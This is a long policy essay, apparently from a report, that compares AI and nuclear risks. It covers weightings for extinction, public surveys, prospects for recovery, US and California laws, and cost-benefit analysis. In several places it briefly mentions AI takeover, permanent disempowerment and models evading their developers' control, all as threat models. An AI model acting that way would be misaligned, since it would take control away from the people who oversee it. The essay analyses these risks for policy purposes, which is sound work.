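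*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* argues that the hypothesis need not be likely, because the value of the future stays small only if humanity has almost no chance of ever getting the risk close to zero. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, another reply, quotes Nick Beckstead's view that it would be a mistake to be very confident either way about whether humanity will last a full billion years. On the population assumptions above, even a 1% chance of lasting that long would make *k* more than 100,000. The second reply also questions the level of constant risk, citing the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who thinks the annual figure of 0.1% used by Nicholas Stern is at least ten times too high. A constant risk of 0.1% a year gives an expected future of about 1,000 years, and 0.01% gives about 10,000. Someone who found the two equally credible should expect about 5,500 years, which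 makes *k* roughly 70.

The objection about near-zero odds is strong against anyone who claims to have shown that the future is short. It is weaker as evidence that *k* is enormous, because the enormous values come entirely from a scenario that nobody knows how to assess. AI's lead over nuclear weapons doesn't depend on that scenario, provided that future lives count substantially.

### How the public answers Parfit's question

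Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's guess about what most people believe. They asked participants to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. They chose 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make recovery more plausible. Participants who ranked no catastrophe first and extinction last then said which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dying or the one between 80% and 100% dying.

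The researchers randomly assigned people to different versions. In one, zebras replaced humans, and in another, the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them. In a third, the researchers reminded participants to consider the long-term consequences and explained that humanity could recover from anything short of extinction. In the "utopia" version, if humanity survived, it went on to a very long future without war, crime or depression. The table gives the percentage who judged the step from 80% to 100% as the greater one.

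| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The British sample had 1,251 people across all five versions, the US sample 855, the student sample 196 and the last group only 71. The percentages include only people who ranked the no-catastrophe outcome first and extinction last. In the basic version, this excluded 17% of the British participants and about a third of the students.

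Parfit was right about most people. Around four in five members of the public who answered the basic question did not choose the step from 80% to 100%. If the badness of the smaller catastrophe is proportional to its deaths, their answers imply a *k* below 1.6. At *k* = 1.6, nuclear weapons still rank above AI on the superforecasters' figures whenever a typical catastrophe with survivors kills more than about 23% of humanity.

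Schubert and colleagues think that people focus on the immediate victims and neglect the long term. The zebra and sterilisation versions were meant to weaken that focus, and both raised the percentage in Britain, although the US rise for sterilisation was too small to be statistically clear. Neglect of the future can't be the whole explanation, because half of the British participants and most of the Americans kept to the majority answer after an explicit reminder of what extinction would rule out. Some of those who switched may have taken the reminder, which was partly in bold type, as a hint about the answer the researchers wanted.

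People don't necessarily believe the premise of the utopia version. In a separate US survey of 183 people by the same researchers, participants expected the future to be only slightly better than the present. They were also close to neutral on whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence, and a very large *k* depends on that premise. Still, the utopia answers show that many people would give extinction extra weight if they believed the future would be wonderful.

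Schubert and colleagues warn against reading the basic answers as considered views, and point out that people who did better on a test of reflective thinking were somewhat more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. That is some evidence for the view, but reflective people can share a mistake. The 86% among people devoted to reducing existential risk is weak evidence about ethics, since believing extinction to be uniquely bad is a common reason for joining that group.

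Later surveys give another reason not to infer an exact *k* from such answers. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, found that about two-thirds of participants in the United States and China said extinction within a century would be bad. In one US sample, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's very highest priority. Another US sample ranked reducing that risk sixth of eight issues on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

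Coleman and colleagues also asked how likely extinction would have to be before it deserved top priority. The median answer was 20%, but it fell to 9.5% among people who had first answered the same question about the death of a city of a million. When comparing extinction with other issues, however, those people gave it no higher priority than the others did. Because these judgements shift so easily, and so independently of one another, they are useful evidence about what people notice, but a government can't use them to decide whether *k* is 1.5 or 5.

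### Acting without a settled view

Few people are certain of any of these theories. A simple way to handle the doubt is to average *k* across them, weighted by how much credence each deserves. Take someone who gives 50% to a person-affecting view with *k* = 1, 20% to a view that values humanity itself and sets *k* at 2, and 30% to counting every future life, with the short future implied by a constant risk of 1 in 6. The average is

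0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.3 × 7.25 ≈ 3.1.

That ranks AI above nuclear weapons on the superforecasters' figures if a typical catastrophe that leaves survivors kills 30% of humanity, and below them if it kills 60%.

Credence in antinatalism has the opposite effect. If antinatalism counts future lives against survival as heavily as the last of those three views counts them in favour, *k* is −5.25. Moving 10 percentage points of credence from the person-affecting view to antinatalism lowers the average to about 2.5. Moving 20 points lowers it to about 1.8, which puts nuclear weapons back in first place at *f* = 0.3. Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long Term*, similarly finds that the value of reducing extinction risk depends on how a person divides their credence between totalism, which adds up all the value in every life, and asymmetric views, which give more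 weight to preventing suffering.

A well-known drawback of averaging is that the theory with the biggest numbers tends to dominate the result. If the person in the example gave just 1% credence to Bostrom's 1.25 million, the average would rise above 12,000 and the other 99% would hardly affect it. Averaging also assumes that a death counts equally on every theory, but the theories have no common unit to guarantee this.

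Voting among the theories avoids this. Each theory's votes are proportional to its credence and go to the hazard it ranks first. In the original example, at *f* = 0.3, the person-affecting view and the view with *k* = 2 both rank nuclear weapons first, so nuclear weapons win by 70% to 30%, whereas averaging would put AI first on the same beliefs. But voting ignores how much worse each theory rates one hazard than the other, and the view with *k* = 2 rates the two almost equally. Bostrom thinks people clearly ought to take moral uncertainty into account, but calls the right way to do so an open question.

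He also offers a reason for caution that doesn't depend on an average. People may be badly confused about what is valuable, and if humanity survives, it could learn more and change course. Extinction would end that chance. Even someone who suspects that future lives don't matter could give extinction some extra weight for this reason. How much depends on whether later generations would become wiser and act on what they learned. The argument carries least weight for a convinced antinatalist, who thinks that every generation spent deciding adds to the harm.

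## Can a catastrophe with survivors do lasting harm comparable to extinction?

Parfit's comparison of two nuclear wars assumes that the survivors of the smaller one would rebuild. If they never did, killing 99% of humanity could destroy almost as much of humanity's future as killing everyone. Even someone who cares only about the long term therefore has a reason to count disasters with survivors, which forecasters consider far more likely than extinction.

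On the superforecasters' 2022 figures, nuclear weapons would threaten humanity's future as much as AI does if about 8% of nuclear catastrophes with survivors caused a permanent loss. Such a loss could happen because survivors never rebuild, because they rebuild under lastingly worse institutions or values, or because a weakened world fails to cope with the next threat. The few published views on recovery suggest a figure below 8%, but they mostly concern the first possibility, whether survivors would rebuild.

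### Where the 8% comes from

Let *q* be the chance that a nuclear catastrophe with survivors destroys humanity's long-term future. The superforecasters' figures were 0.38% for extinction by AI, 0.074% for extinction by nuclear weapons and 3.926% for a nuclear catastrophe with survivors. If AI disasters with survivors cause no permanent loss, the two hazards are level when

0.074 + 3.926*q* = 0.38, so *q* = 0.306 ÷ 3.926 ≈ 7.8%.

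The specialists' figures give a break-even *q* of about 33%. At the other extreme, combining the best-scoring superforecasters' 0.088% estimate for extinction by AI with all superforecasters' nuclear figures lowers the break-even *q* to 0.4%.

In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, an interview by Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), Ord said that halving humanity's potential would be half as bad as an outright existential catastrophe. On that reasoning, a 16% chance of losing half of that potential is as bad as an 8% chance of losing all of it.

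Nobody can measure *q*, but this comparison only requires judging whether it is above or below 8%. Rowe and Beard (2018) point out in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments* that setting priorities may only require knowing which of two risks is greater, and that exact figures easily lead to overconfidence.

### Would the survivors rebuild?

The most detailed analysis of what happens to survivors is Luisa Rodriguez's *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?* (2020). She judged how likely each of three catastrophes was to lead to extinction within about a generation.

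| Killed | Survivors | Other damage | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None | "Exceedingly unlikely" |
| 90% | 800 million | Ruined infrastructure, severe cooling | "Very unlikely" |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Ruined infrastructure, temporary climate change | "Fairly unlikely" |

Rodriguez thinks extinction becomes more likely than survival only if the population falls to somewhere between 8,000 and 80,000 people. A population of 100 to 1,000 might have enough genetic diversity to repopulate the Earth.

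Survivors would have a "grace period" of roughly one to ten years, living on stored food and other supplies while they learned to farm, fish or hunt. Learning might be hard. More than 100 members of the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic because they lacked the hunting skills of the local Inuit, who thrived there. But between 1 and 2 billion people today are probably subsistence farmers, and Rodriguez found that a single survival handbook contained most of the knowledge that such lost expeditions had lacked.

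She also calculated how pessimistic someone would have to be to expect extinction. If *n* groups of survivors each have a probability *w* of dying out, and their fates are independent, the chance that all die out is *wⁿ*. In the worst of her three cases, the 800,000 survivors might form 80 groups of 10,000. If each group had a 99% chance of dying out, the chance of extinction would be 0.99⁸⁰, or about 45%. If each group had a 90% chance, the highest she finds believable, the chance of extinction would be about 1 in 5,000.

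The assumption of independence matters a great deal, and Rodriguez acknowledges that a nuclear winter would affect every group. If there were a 5% chance of conditions that no group could survive, the risk of extinction would be at least 5% no matter how many groups there were. She calls the work a first step, and spent only about an hour on each of the main questions in the 99.99% case.

Her analysis supports the superforecasters' low figure for nuclear extinction, which presumably accounts for survivors starving in the following years. It provides less evidence about *q*, because she left out permanent technological stagnation, lasting dystopia and a second catastrophe. She later studied whether survivors would rebuild industry, but now considers her conclusion too optimistic and has not quantified the change.

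### Evidence from past disasters

The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of Europe's people, and Ord puts its toll at 5% to 14% of humanity. It was roughly as deadly as the smallest global catastrophe the 2022 tournament counted, though the deaths were spread over more than five years. Europe recovered and later industrialised. A commenter on Rodriguez's post adds that neither the Black Death nor smallpox in the Americas caused food production per survivor to break down.

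This suggests that *q* is close to zero for catastrophes just above the threshold, so most of the danger must come from larger ones. If only a third of nuclear catastrophes were severe enough to threaten recovery, about 23% of that third would have to cause a permanent loss for the overall figure to reach 7.8%.

Past disasters are a weaker guide to the larger wars. The Black Death left buildings, tools and farmland intact, while a nuclear war would destroy cities and could ruin harvests for years. Past collapses were also regional. After the Bronze Age collapse around 1177 BC (covered in the collection *How Worlds Collapse*), Greece lost writing for about four centuries, then regained it by adapting the Phoenician alphabet. After a worldwide collapse there might be no unaffected neighbour to learn from, although many books would survive.

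In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill also expects survivors to rebuild, even after losses far greater than those of the Black Death. They would have better crops than early farmers had and could learn from the machines and books left behind. One of his main concerns is that people are burning the easy-to-reach coal that a second industrial revolution might need.

Numerical estimates are scarce. One participant in an online discussion used a working assumption that collapse was ten times as likely as direct extinction, but that humanity would recover nine times out of ten. The resulting 10% chance of failing to recover applies only if civilisation collapses, so it can't be compared directly with the 7.8% break-even. If half of nuclear catastrophes caused a worldwide collapse, *q* would be 5%, and it would reach 7.8% only if survivors failed to rebuild after about 16% of collapses.

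Ord's 2020 list implies a lower figure. His 1 in 1,000 estimate for nuclear war covers both extinction and unrecoverable collapse. If the chance of a nuclear catastrophe is 4%, as the superforecasters estimated, then about 1 in 40 such catastrophes would end humanity's future. That share would have to be nearly 1 in 10 for nuclear weapons to match AI.

### Rebuilding more than once

A civilisation that recovers could collapse again, because regaining advanced technology would bring back its dangers as well as its wealth. *Fruit-picking as an existential risk* notes that very little research looks beyond the chance of eventual "recovery", a word that authors rarely define. The essay defines it as regaining technology up to the level at which a civilisation could cause its own collapse.

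Each attempt to rebuild may also be harder than the last. In *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe*, the first rebuilt civilisation probably has coal, but later ones may find no fossil fuels worth extracting. They could reuse metal from old vehicles and buildings, though they would lose some each time.

An invented example shows how this increases the harm from a catastrophe. Suppose any technological civilisation has a 50% chance of reaching lasting safety before it collapses. Survivors have a 90% chance of recovering from a first collapse, a 50% chance of recovering from a second, and no chance of recovering from a third.

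- The third civilisation has a 50% chance of reaching safety.
- The second has a 50% chance, plus 50% × 50% × 50% for succeeding after another collapse, which makes 62.5%.
- The first has a 50% chance, plus 50% × 90% × 62.5%, which makes about 78%.

If the first civilisation collapses, humanity's chance of eventually reaching safety falls from 78% to about 56% (a 90% chance of recovery times a 62.5% chance of reaching safety after that). Extinction would reduce the chance to zero, so the collapse does about 28% as much harm. Counting only the risk that the first recovery fails would put the harm at 10%.

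*Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe* also allows for the possibility that rebuilt societies would be more careful with dangerous technology. If this extra care gave the second civilisation a 70% chance of reaching safety before any further collapse, the loss would fall to about 18%. The example supports a higher *q* than the usual discussion of recovery does, but only if later recoveries are much harder.

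### Worse institutions or values

Survivors of a catastrophe could regain all their technology and still lose much of what makes the future worth having. Counting people and factories is therefore not enough to measure recovery. After European diseases killed up to 90% of the people in the Americas, the population eventually grew again, but many survivors and their descendants lived under colonial rule for centuries.

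Disasters can make societies stricter or more equal. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) cites research linking natural disasters and ecological stress to "tighter" cultures, which have stricter rules and punish people more severely for breaking them. But *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) cites the historian Walter Scheidel's finding that wealth inequality within countries tends to grow until a plague, revolution, mass war or state collapse reduces it.

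A change for the worse would also have to be permanent to do as much harm as extinction. A tyranny that lasted 300 years would be terrible for the people living under it but would take up little of a future lasting many thousands of years. Past tyrannies ended when rulers died, armies rebelled or other states defeated them. Rulers with the loyal AI armies that Ord describes might be much harder to remove, so the danger of permanent tyranny would be greatest if a nuclear catastrophe happened after AI had become very capable.

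What counts as a loss also depends on a person's values. Cremer and Kemp describe a future in which people live sustainably and equitably for a billion years without major technological progress. By Bostrom's definition this is an existential catastrophe, because humanity never reaches technological maturity. Many people would disagree, and someone who finds that future acceptable should use a lower *q*. If a permanent return to farming accounted for half of a 10% *q*, removing it would lower *q* to 5%, below the superforecasters' break-even.

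### A weakened world and the next threat

Ord calls something an existential risk factor if it makes an existential catastrophe more likely or makes humanity less able to respond to one. A risk factor need not be able to destroy humanity's future on its own. He measures it by how much lower the total risk would be without it.

His main example is war between great powers, including a cold war. He guesses that eliminating it would remove about a tenth of all existential risk this century, because countries would cooperate more and build fewer weapons. With a total risk of 1 in 6, that comes to about 1.7 percentage points, or 17 times his direct estimate for nuclear war. Great-power war would then rank third, behind AI and engineered pandemics.

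These figures overlap. If war raises every risk in proportion, 1 of the 1.7 percentage points is risk from AI, and eliminating war would reduce AI's risk from 10% to 9%. AI would still rank first. War makes countries less able to control AI together, which adds more risk the more dangerous AI is.

Ord's rough guess for climate change as a risk factor is 0.1% to 1%. Besides directly harming people, warming could strain relations between countries and use up their capacity to solve other problems. He suggests this stress might raise the risks from AI and engineered pandemics by a tenth. These guesses are loose, since an increase of that size would be more than a percentage point on his own figures for those two hazards, slightly above the top of his range.

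Ord is more sceptical of "double catastrophes", which require two unlikely disasters. If each has a 1 in 100 chance and they are independent, the chance of both is 1 in 10,000. He also considers a 1 in 20 chance of extreme warming that makes natural pandemics ten times as dangerous. He puts the existential risk from natural pandemics at 1 in 10,000, so this would add only about 1 in 22,000. Raising the risk from AI by a tenth, from 10% to 11%, would add more than 200 times as much.

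Kemp and colleagues give reasons to doubt that such disasters are independent, since climate change could start international conflicts and spread disease. They report that, with medium-high emissions and population growth, around 2 billion people would live in places with an average temperature above 29°C by about 2070, compared with 30 million today. Many of these places are in countries that are already politically unstable. The chance that the four largest maize-growing regions lose more than a tenth of their output in a given year rises from 7% at 2°C of warming to 86% at 4°C.

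*Climate Endgame* also describes "latent risk", which is dormant in some conditions and active in others. A rich country at peace can import food after a bad harvest, but survivors of a nuclear war might not be able to. Warming could therefore "irrevocably undermine" recovery from a nuclear war even if it would not have caused a collapse by itself. This is a good reason to think *q* will rise over the century if warming continues. But the paper proposes a research programme and does not estimate how likely any of this is.

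### Is the line between extinction and catastrophe arbitrary?

Cremer and Kemp call the distinction between existential and merely catastrophic risks "hazy and arbitrary". They argue that nobody understands societies well enough to know which disasters would permanently change humanity's course. They would ask how much a particular hazard raises the overall chance of extinction, given the weaknesses of the world it strikes, rather than whether it could kill everyone.

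They think the usual approach unfairly favours AI. Researchers have far more data on climate change than on AI and can rule out some of the worst climate scenarios, but nobody can yet rule out speculative ways AI might kill everyone. So a hazard can receive more attention because people know less about it.

This is a fair criticism of lists that sort hazards into those that threaten humanity's future and those that don't. It applies less to the 2022 forecasts, which include a probability for every hazard at each death toll. Ord's test for risk factors is also close to the question Cremer and Kemp recommend, since it measures how much each hazard adds to the total risk. Cremer and Kemp still keep extinction and global catastrophe as separate subjects of study, but they object to treating a hazard as belonging to only one of them.

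Counting the damage that hazards do indirectly would not necessarily move AI down the list, because AI's indirect damage would count along with that of war and climate change. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) applies Ord's idea of a risk factor to AI that already exists or soon will, and *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) separates "decisive" AI risks from "accumulative" ones.

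### AI disasters with survivors

The 7.8% break-even assumes that an AI disaster with survivors never causes a permanent loss, which minimizes AI's estimated harm. If such disasters were as likely as nuclear ones to cause a permanent loss, the superforecasters' break-even would rise to 14%. On the specialists' figures, AI would still rank above nuclear disasters, whatever that probability was.

The table uses the superforecasters' figures to show how likely a permanent loss would have to be, after a nuclear catastrophe with survivors, for nuclear weapons to match AI. A negative value means the AI disaster makes humanity's future safer overall.

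| Chance of permanent loss after an AI disaster with survivors | Nuclear *q* needed to match AI |
|---|---|
| −5% | 5.6% |
| 0% | 7.8% |
| 10% | 12% |
| 20% | 17% |
| 50% | 30% |

Which row applies depends on what kind of AI disaster forecasters had in mind. If most were takeovers, survivors would usually have lost control of their future for good, and the chance of permanent loss could be well above 50%. Nuclear weapons could then hardly match AI for lasting harm. If most were accidents, or attacks by people using AI, the survivors would still be in charge and might recover as they would from a war.

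They might also take precautions they had previously resisted. After the Cuban Missile Crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line between their leaders. Kemp and colleagues credit the idea of nuclear winter with encouraging disarmament in the 1980s, although no such winter had happened. An AI disaster could similarly lead governments to agree on limits that prevent a worse one, as some LEAP members expected.

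Fear after a catastrophe could also lead to a dangerous response. Cremer and Kemp discuss Bostrom's argument that preventing some catastrophes might require surveillance of everyone, and warn that an authoritarian state could take over such a system. Governments that built one after an AI disaster might prevent the next attack but also make their own rule much harder to end.

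## Which measure should public bodies use to set priorities?

Governments can justify cheap work against AI, nuclear and biological catastrophes without deciding whether extinction deserves extra weight. The choice of measure matters more when they consider expensive policies or split a fixed budget between AI and nuclear weapons. Expected deaths are the best starting point for those decisions, with an openly stated extra weight for extinction. A fixed death-toll threshold is better for triggering legal duties than for ranking hazards.

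### Measures already in law

The US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in December 2022 as part of a defence bill. Its definitions, in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, describe existential risk as the potential for human extinction and global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". The Act sets no minimum death toll for a global catastrophe, and its definition of existential risk leaves out permanent disempowerment.

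The Act requires a report to Congress within a year and then every ten years. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the law, *Title 6—Domestic Security*, the report includes an estimate of the likelihood and possible harm of these risks over the next 30 years. The Department of Homeland Security asked RAND for the underlying assessment, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), which covers the six hazards in the table.

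| Hazard | What the assessment gives for likelihood |
|---|---|
| AI | "Deeply uncertain", and dependent on human decisions |
| Nuclear war | Published estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% |
| Severe pandemic | Natural outbreaks will increase; little evidence on engineered ones |
| Climate change | Less than 1% for warming above 4°C |
| Supervolcano | About one super-eruption in 15,000 years |
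| Asteroid or comet | About one impact with global devastation in 10 million years |

Nobody could rank the hazards from this table, and Willis and colleagues did not try. They argued that there is too little evidence for many of the probabilities, and that even careful surveys of experts would probably be inadequate for risks as new as AI. They also thought that comparing such different processes by probability would "submerge more information than it would reveal". Instead they described how each hazard could unfold and where people could intervene. They expected the risk from nuclear war, pandemics and climate change to rise over the following decade, but could not say with any confidence how much the risk from AI would change.

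The assessment counts four kinds of harm: deaths, damage to ecosystems, disruption of economies and governments, and loss of human capabilities such as control over one's surroundings. It can therefore include an AI takeover that kills nobody, and it lists disempowerment as a possible result of AI. But it offers little help to an official dividing a budget. Anyone who funds one hazard ahead of another relies on a guess about their sizes, and that guess is harder to challenge if it isn't written down.

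The assessment also omits advice on responding to and recovering from an AI disaster, though it gives such advice for every other hazard. It calls this step "not applicable" to AI because the pathways and outcomes are too uncertain. Yet it also warns that AI could make nuclear war and pandemics worse, and food stocks and faster vaccines would help after those disasters whether or not AI had contributed.

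California adopted a much lower threshold in 2025. Its law SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk. The law treats harm as catastrophic if a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve an advanced model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

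LEAP's threshold for a global catastrophe, 800 million deaths, is 16 million times as high as the threshold of 50 in California's SB 53. The low threshold suits the law's purpose, because a regulator wants developers to prepare for, and learn from, incidents that happen early and often enough to study. But it puts an attack that kills 60 people in the same class as one that kills everyone, and the law's requirement of a single incident excludes a gradual loss of human control. SB 53 also covers only AI, so a government can't use it to decide whether AI deserves more money than disease.

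Higher thresholds have problems too. Willis and colleagues point out that cancer kills about 10 million people a year and cardiovascular disease more than 20 million, enough to pass the 10-million-death threshold for a global catastrophe. People who use that threshold evidently mean something new and sudden, though they define it only by the number of deaths. The Lancet Commission's count of healthy years lost, by contrast, includes long-running diseases.

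### Counting only people alive today

Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that the US government should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations don't matter at all. They use cost-benefit analysis, which US agencies already apply to road safety and pollution rules. This method puts a dollar value on preventing one expected death, called the "value of a statistical life". If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, together they would pay $7 million to prevent one expected death.

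In "How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?", Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. For the next hundred years they use Ord's estimates of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. They then propose a ten-year package of measures costing less than $400 billion and assume it would lower the risk of a global catastrophe over the decade by 0.1 percentage points.

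| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a catastrophe in 100 years | 1 − 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95 | about 17% |
| Chance in the next ten years, if the risk is constant | 1 − 0.83^(1/10) | about 1.85% |
| An American's chance of dying in one | 5/9 × 1.85% | about 1% |
| American deaths the package prevents | 0.055% × 330 million | 181,500 |
| Value at $7 million each | 181,500 × $7 million | $1.27 trillion |
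| Value today, discounted at 7% a year for ten years | $1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ | $646 billion |
| Share going to Americans alive today | 80% of $646 billion | $517 billion |

The 5/9 comes from 5 billion deaths in a population of up to 9 billion. Even the last figure exceeds the cost of the package. The $7 million is the low end of the US Department of Transportation's range, and the 7% discount rate is the highest that US regulators ask agencies to use. Shulman and Thornley consider a reduction of 0.5 percentage points more realistic. With that reduction, the department's main value of $11.8 million and a 3% discount rate, the benefits come to about $8 trillion, more than 20 times the cost.

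The 17% is probably too high for a count of deaths. Ord's 10% for AI includes takeovers that most people survive, but the calculation treats all of it as events that kill at least 5 billion. If such takeovers made up half of that 10%, the total would be about 12% over the century and 1.3% over the decade. A 0.1-point reduction would then be worth the same but harder to achieve.

The package is harder to justify on the superforecasters' 2022 figures. If catastrophes with survivors kill 30% of people on average, those figures give each person about a 0.3% chance per decade of being killed by AI, nuclear weapons or engineered pathogens, compared with 1% on Shulman and Thornley's estimates. On the cautious assumptions, the package would have to remove about 11% of that risk to be worth $400 billion. On Shulman and Thornley's estimates, removing about 3% would be enough.

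Most of the package can pass a cost-benefit test without any forecast of an unprecedented disaster. About $300 billion of its itemised costs are for measures against biological threats, including vaccines, protective equipment and a network to search waterways and sewage for new pathogens. This is the strongest part of Shulman and Thornley's case because it relies on an event that has already happened. They cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. At that cost, lowering the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the biological measures would cost per year. Pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century, so this would mean cutting the risk by a fifth.

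### Objections to the calculation

The reduction of 0.1 percentage points is the weakest number. To support it, Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a large set of worlds that match the evidence about ours, and say that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This explains what the claim means but gives no evidence for it. In a discussion below the online version of *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes*, they agreed that speculative estimates are a major problem. They added, correctly, that an unbiased guess is as likely to be too low as too high, but people who propose a policy are rarely unbiased about how well it will work.

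A commenter there raised two further objections. One is that a package can pass on average while some of its parts fail. Suppose half of a $400 billion package produces $500 billion in benefits and the other half produces $146 billion, less than its $200 billion cost. The whole package passes, but a government applying the test properly would fund only the first half. The authors replied that realistic assumptions would probably let every measure pass, but showing this would require a separate estimate for each measure.

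The other objection is that the benefits to a smaller or poorer country may not cover the cost. Britain has about a fifth as many people as the United States, and the commenter thought its government valued a life at about a fifth of the American figure. The benefits to Britain would then be a twenty-fifth of $646 billion, or about $26 billion, far below the cost. Shulman and Thornley suggest that countries could share the cost. The commenter replied that such agreements are notoriously hard to reach, even when they would benefit everyone.

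Discounting also deserves more scrutiny than it gets in this debate. At 7% a year, a death in 50 years counts for about a thirtieth as much as a death today, and at 3% for a little under a quarter. Today's ten-year-olds will be 60 by then. Much of AI's forecast risk falls late in the century, and a high discount rate gives little weight to disasters then, even when they would kill people who have already been born.

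### Should governments adopt longtermist priorities?

Shulman and Thornley are sympathetic to longtermism but think governments should not act on its strong form, which treats the absence of future generations as an overwhelming loss. If extinction is that bad, almost any sacrifice by people alive today is worth a tiny reduction in its probability. A government that accepted this might pay scientists large salaries to stay away from slightly risky technologies, or build underground colonies whose residents train to restart civilisation. Voters would not keep a government in office if it raised taxes and cut pensions, medical care, parks and the arts to fund such projects.

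They also think the extra safety would be small, because many of the best measures already pass a cost-benefit test and measures added after them reduce risk by less. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that an outbreak of that size becomes an existential catastrophe, so the overall risk is 1%. Safer laboratories that halved the chance of an outbreak would cut the overall risk by half a percentage point. But if an early-warning network had already halved the chance that an outbreak becomes a catastrophe, the same laboratories would cut the overall risk by only a quarter of a point.

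Longtermists can still influence policy by persuading other citizens. Shulman and Thornley would include people's willingness to pay for their moral commitments in the cost-benefit test. Refuges where a few survivors could outlast a disaster and rebuild would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, because they would save too few of the people now alive. But if each American were willing to pay $5 a year to improve humanity's long-term prospects, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges.

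The argument from extreme sacrifice works against a government that maximises the value of the future without limit, but not against everyone who gives future people weight. Many people think all lives matter equally wherever they are, yet accept limits on what a state may take from its citizens to help foreigners. A longtermist can accept similar limits on what it may take to help future people. In *The Precipice*, Ord suggested raising spending on existential risk at least a hundredfold and perhaps, eventually, to 1% of world output, a large increase that still wouldn't require abolishing pensions. The main advantage of cost-benefit analysis for a finance ministry is that it provides a rule for when the next safety measure costs too much, which limits on sacrifice don't.

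Willis and colleagues also discuss critics who worry that existential-risk work draws money and attention away from people AI already harms, for instance through invasions of privacy. Counting only people alive today does not fully answer this concern, since a small chance of billions of deaths can still outweigh a certain harm to thousands. Willis and colleagues looked for policies that people with different ethical views could accept, such as making communities more resilient to ordinary and extreme disasters.

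### Do short-term and long-term concern recommend the same work?

In *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander argued that long-termism and concern about existential risk rarely lead to different actions. A disaster that might kill everyone within a few decades could kill the reader, their friends and their children, so nobody needs a theory about distant generations to want to prevent it.

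This is easy to accept at a 10% chance of catastrophe, but the superforecasters' lower figures are a better test. One example is the AI part of Shulman and Thornley's package, which costs at most $10 billion. On their cautious assumptions, preventing a death ten years from now is worth about $3.6 million today, so the AI work would have to prevent about 2,800 expected American deaths to justify that cost.

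The superforecasters gave AI only a 0.01% chance of killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2030. If catastrophes with survivors kill 30% of people, that comes to about 10,000 expected American deaths. To repay the $10 billion, the work would have to eliminate more than a quarter of the risk, which few people would promise. By 2050, though, the expected deaths rise to about 790,000. Even if all of those deaths came 25 years from now and the government discounted them at 7%, removing about 1% of the risk would be enough. Using the best-scoring superforecasters' figures, the work would have to remove about 1.7%.

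Alexander's claim therefore holds for cheap AI safety work, even on low forecasts, if the government looks beyond the next few years. It is less reliable for expensive policies. On the same assumptions, a long delay in AI development that cost the United States $1 trillion and halved the risk from AI up to 2050 would have benefits of about $0.5 trillion using the superforecasters' forecasts and $4.8 trillion using the AI experts'. Someone who trusts the superforecasters should reject the delay if they count only deaths, but accept it if they think extinction is more than about nine times as bad as the deaths it includes.

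The two outlooks can also lead governments to divide money differently. Shulman and Thornley cite Ord's estimates of 5% for full-scale nuclear war and 0.1% for existential catastrophe from nuclear war. Ord puts AI at 10%, so its risk is twice that of nuclear war if a government counts disasters that kill billions, and 100 times if it counts existential catastrophes. Shulman and Thornley expect a longtermist government with a fixed budget to move some money from nuclear work to AI and pandemics, but they expect this to have little effect on existential risk because the best AI and pandemic projects would already have funding. That is plausible if the budget is generous, but a government that can afford only a few projects has to choose between these risks.

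### Four ways to set priorities

A public body could rank hazards by their chance of causing extinction, by their chance of killing more than a set number of people, or by expected deaths. It could also give each of these measures some weight.

| Rule | Evidence it needs | Democratic legitimacy | Sensitivity to guesses about tiny probabilities | Future people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Forecasts of an event with no precedent | Weak unless voters accept the extra weight on extinction | Very high | Protects their chance to exist |
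| Fixed death toll | Past records at low tolls, forecasts at high ones | Easy to explain, but somebody has to choose the toll | Low at low tolls | Ignores them |
| Expected deaths | Probabilities and death tolls for disasters of every size | Strong, because each living person counts equally | High for AI, lower for pandemics | Ignores those who would never be born |
| Portfolio | All of the above | Strong if legislators set the weights in public | Moderate | Depends on the weight for extinction |

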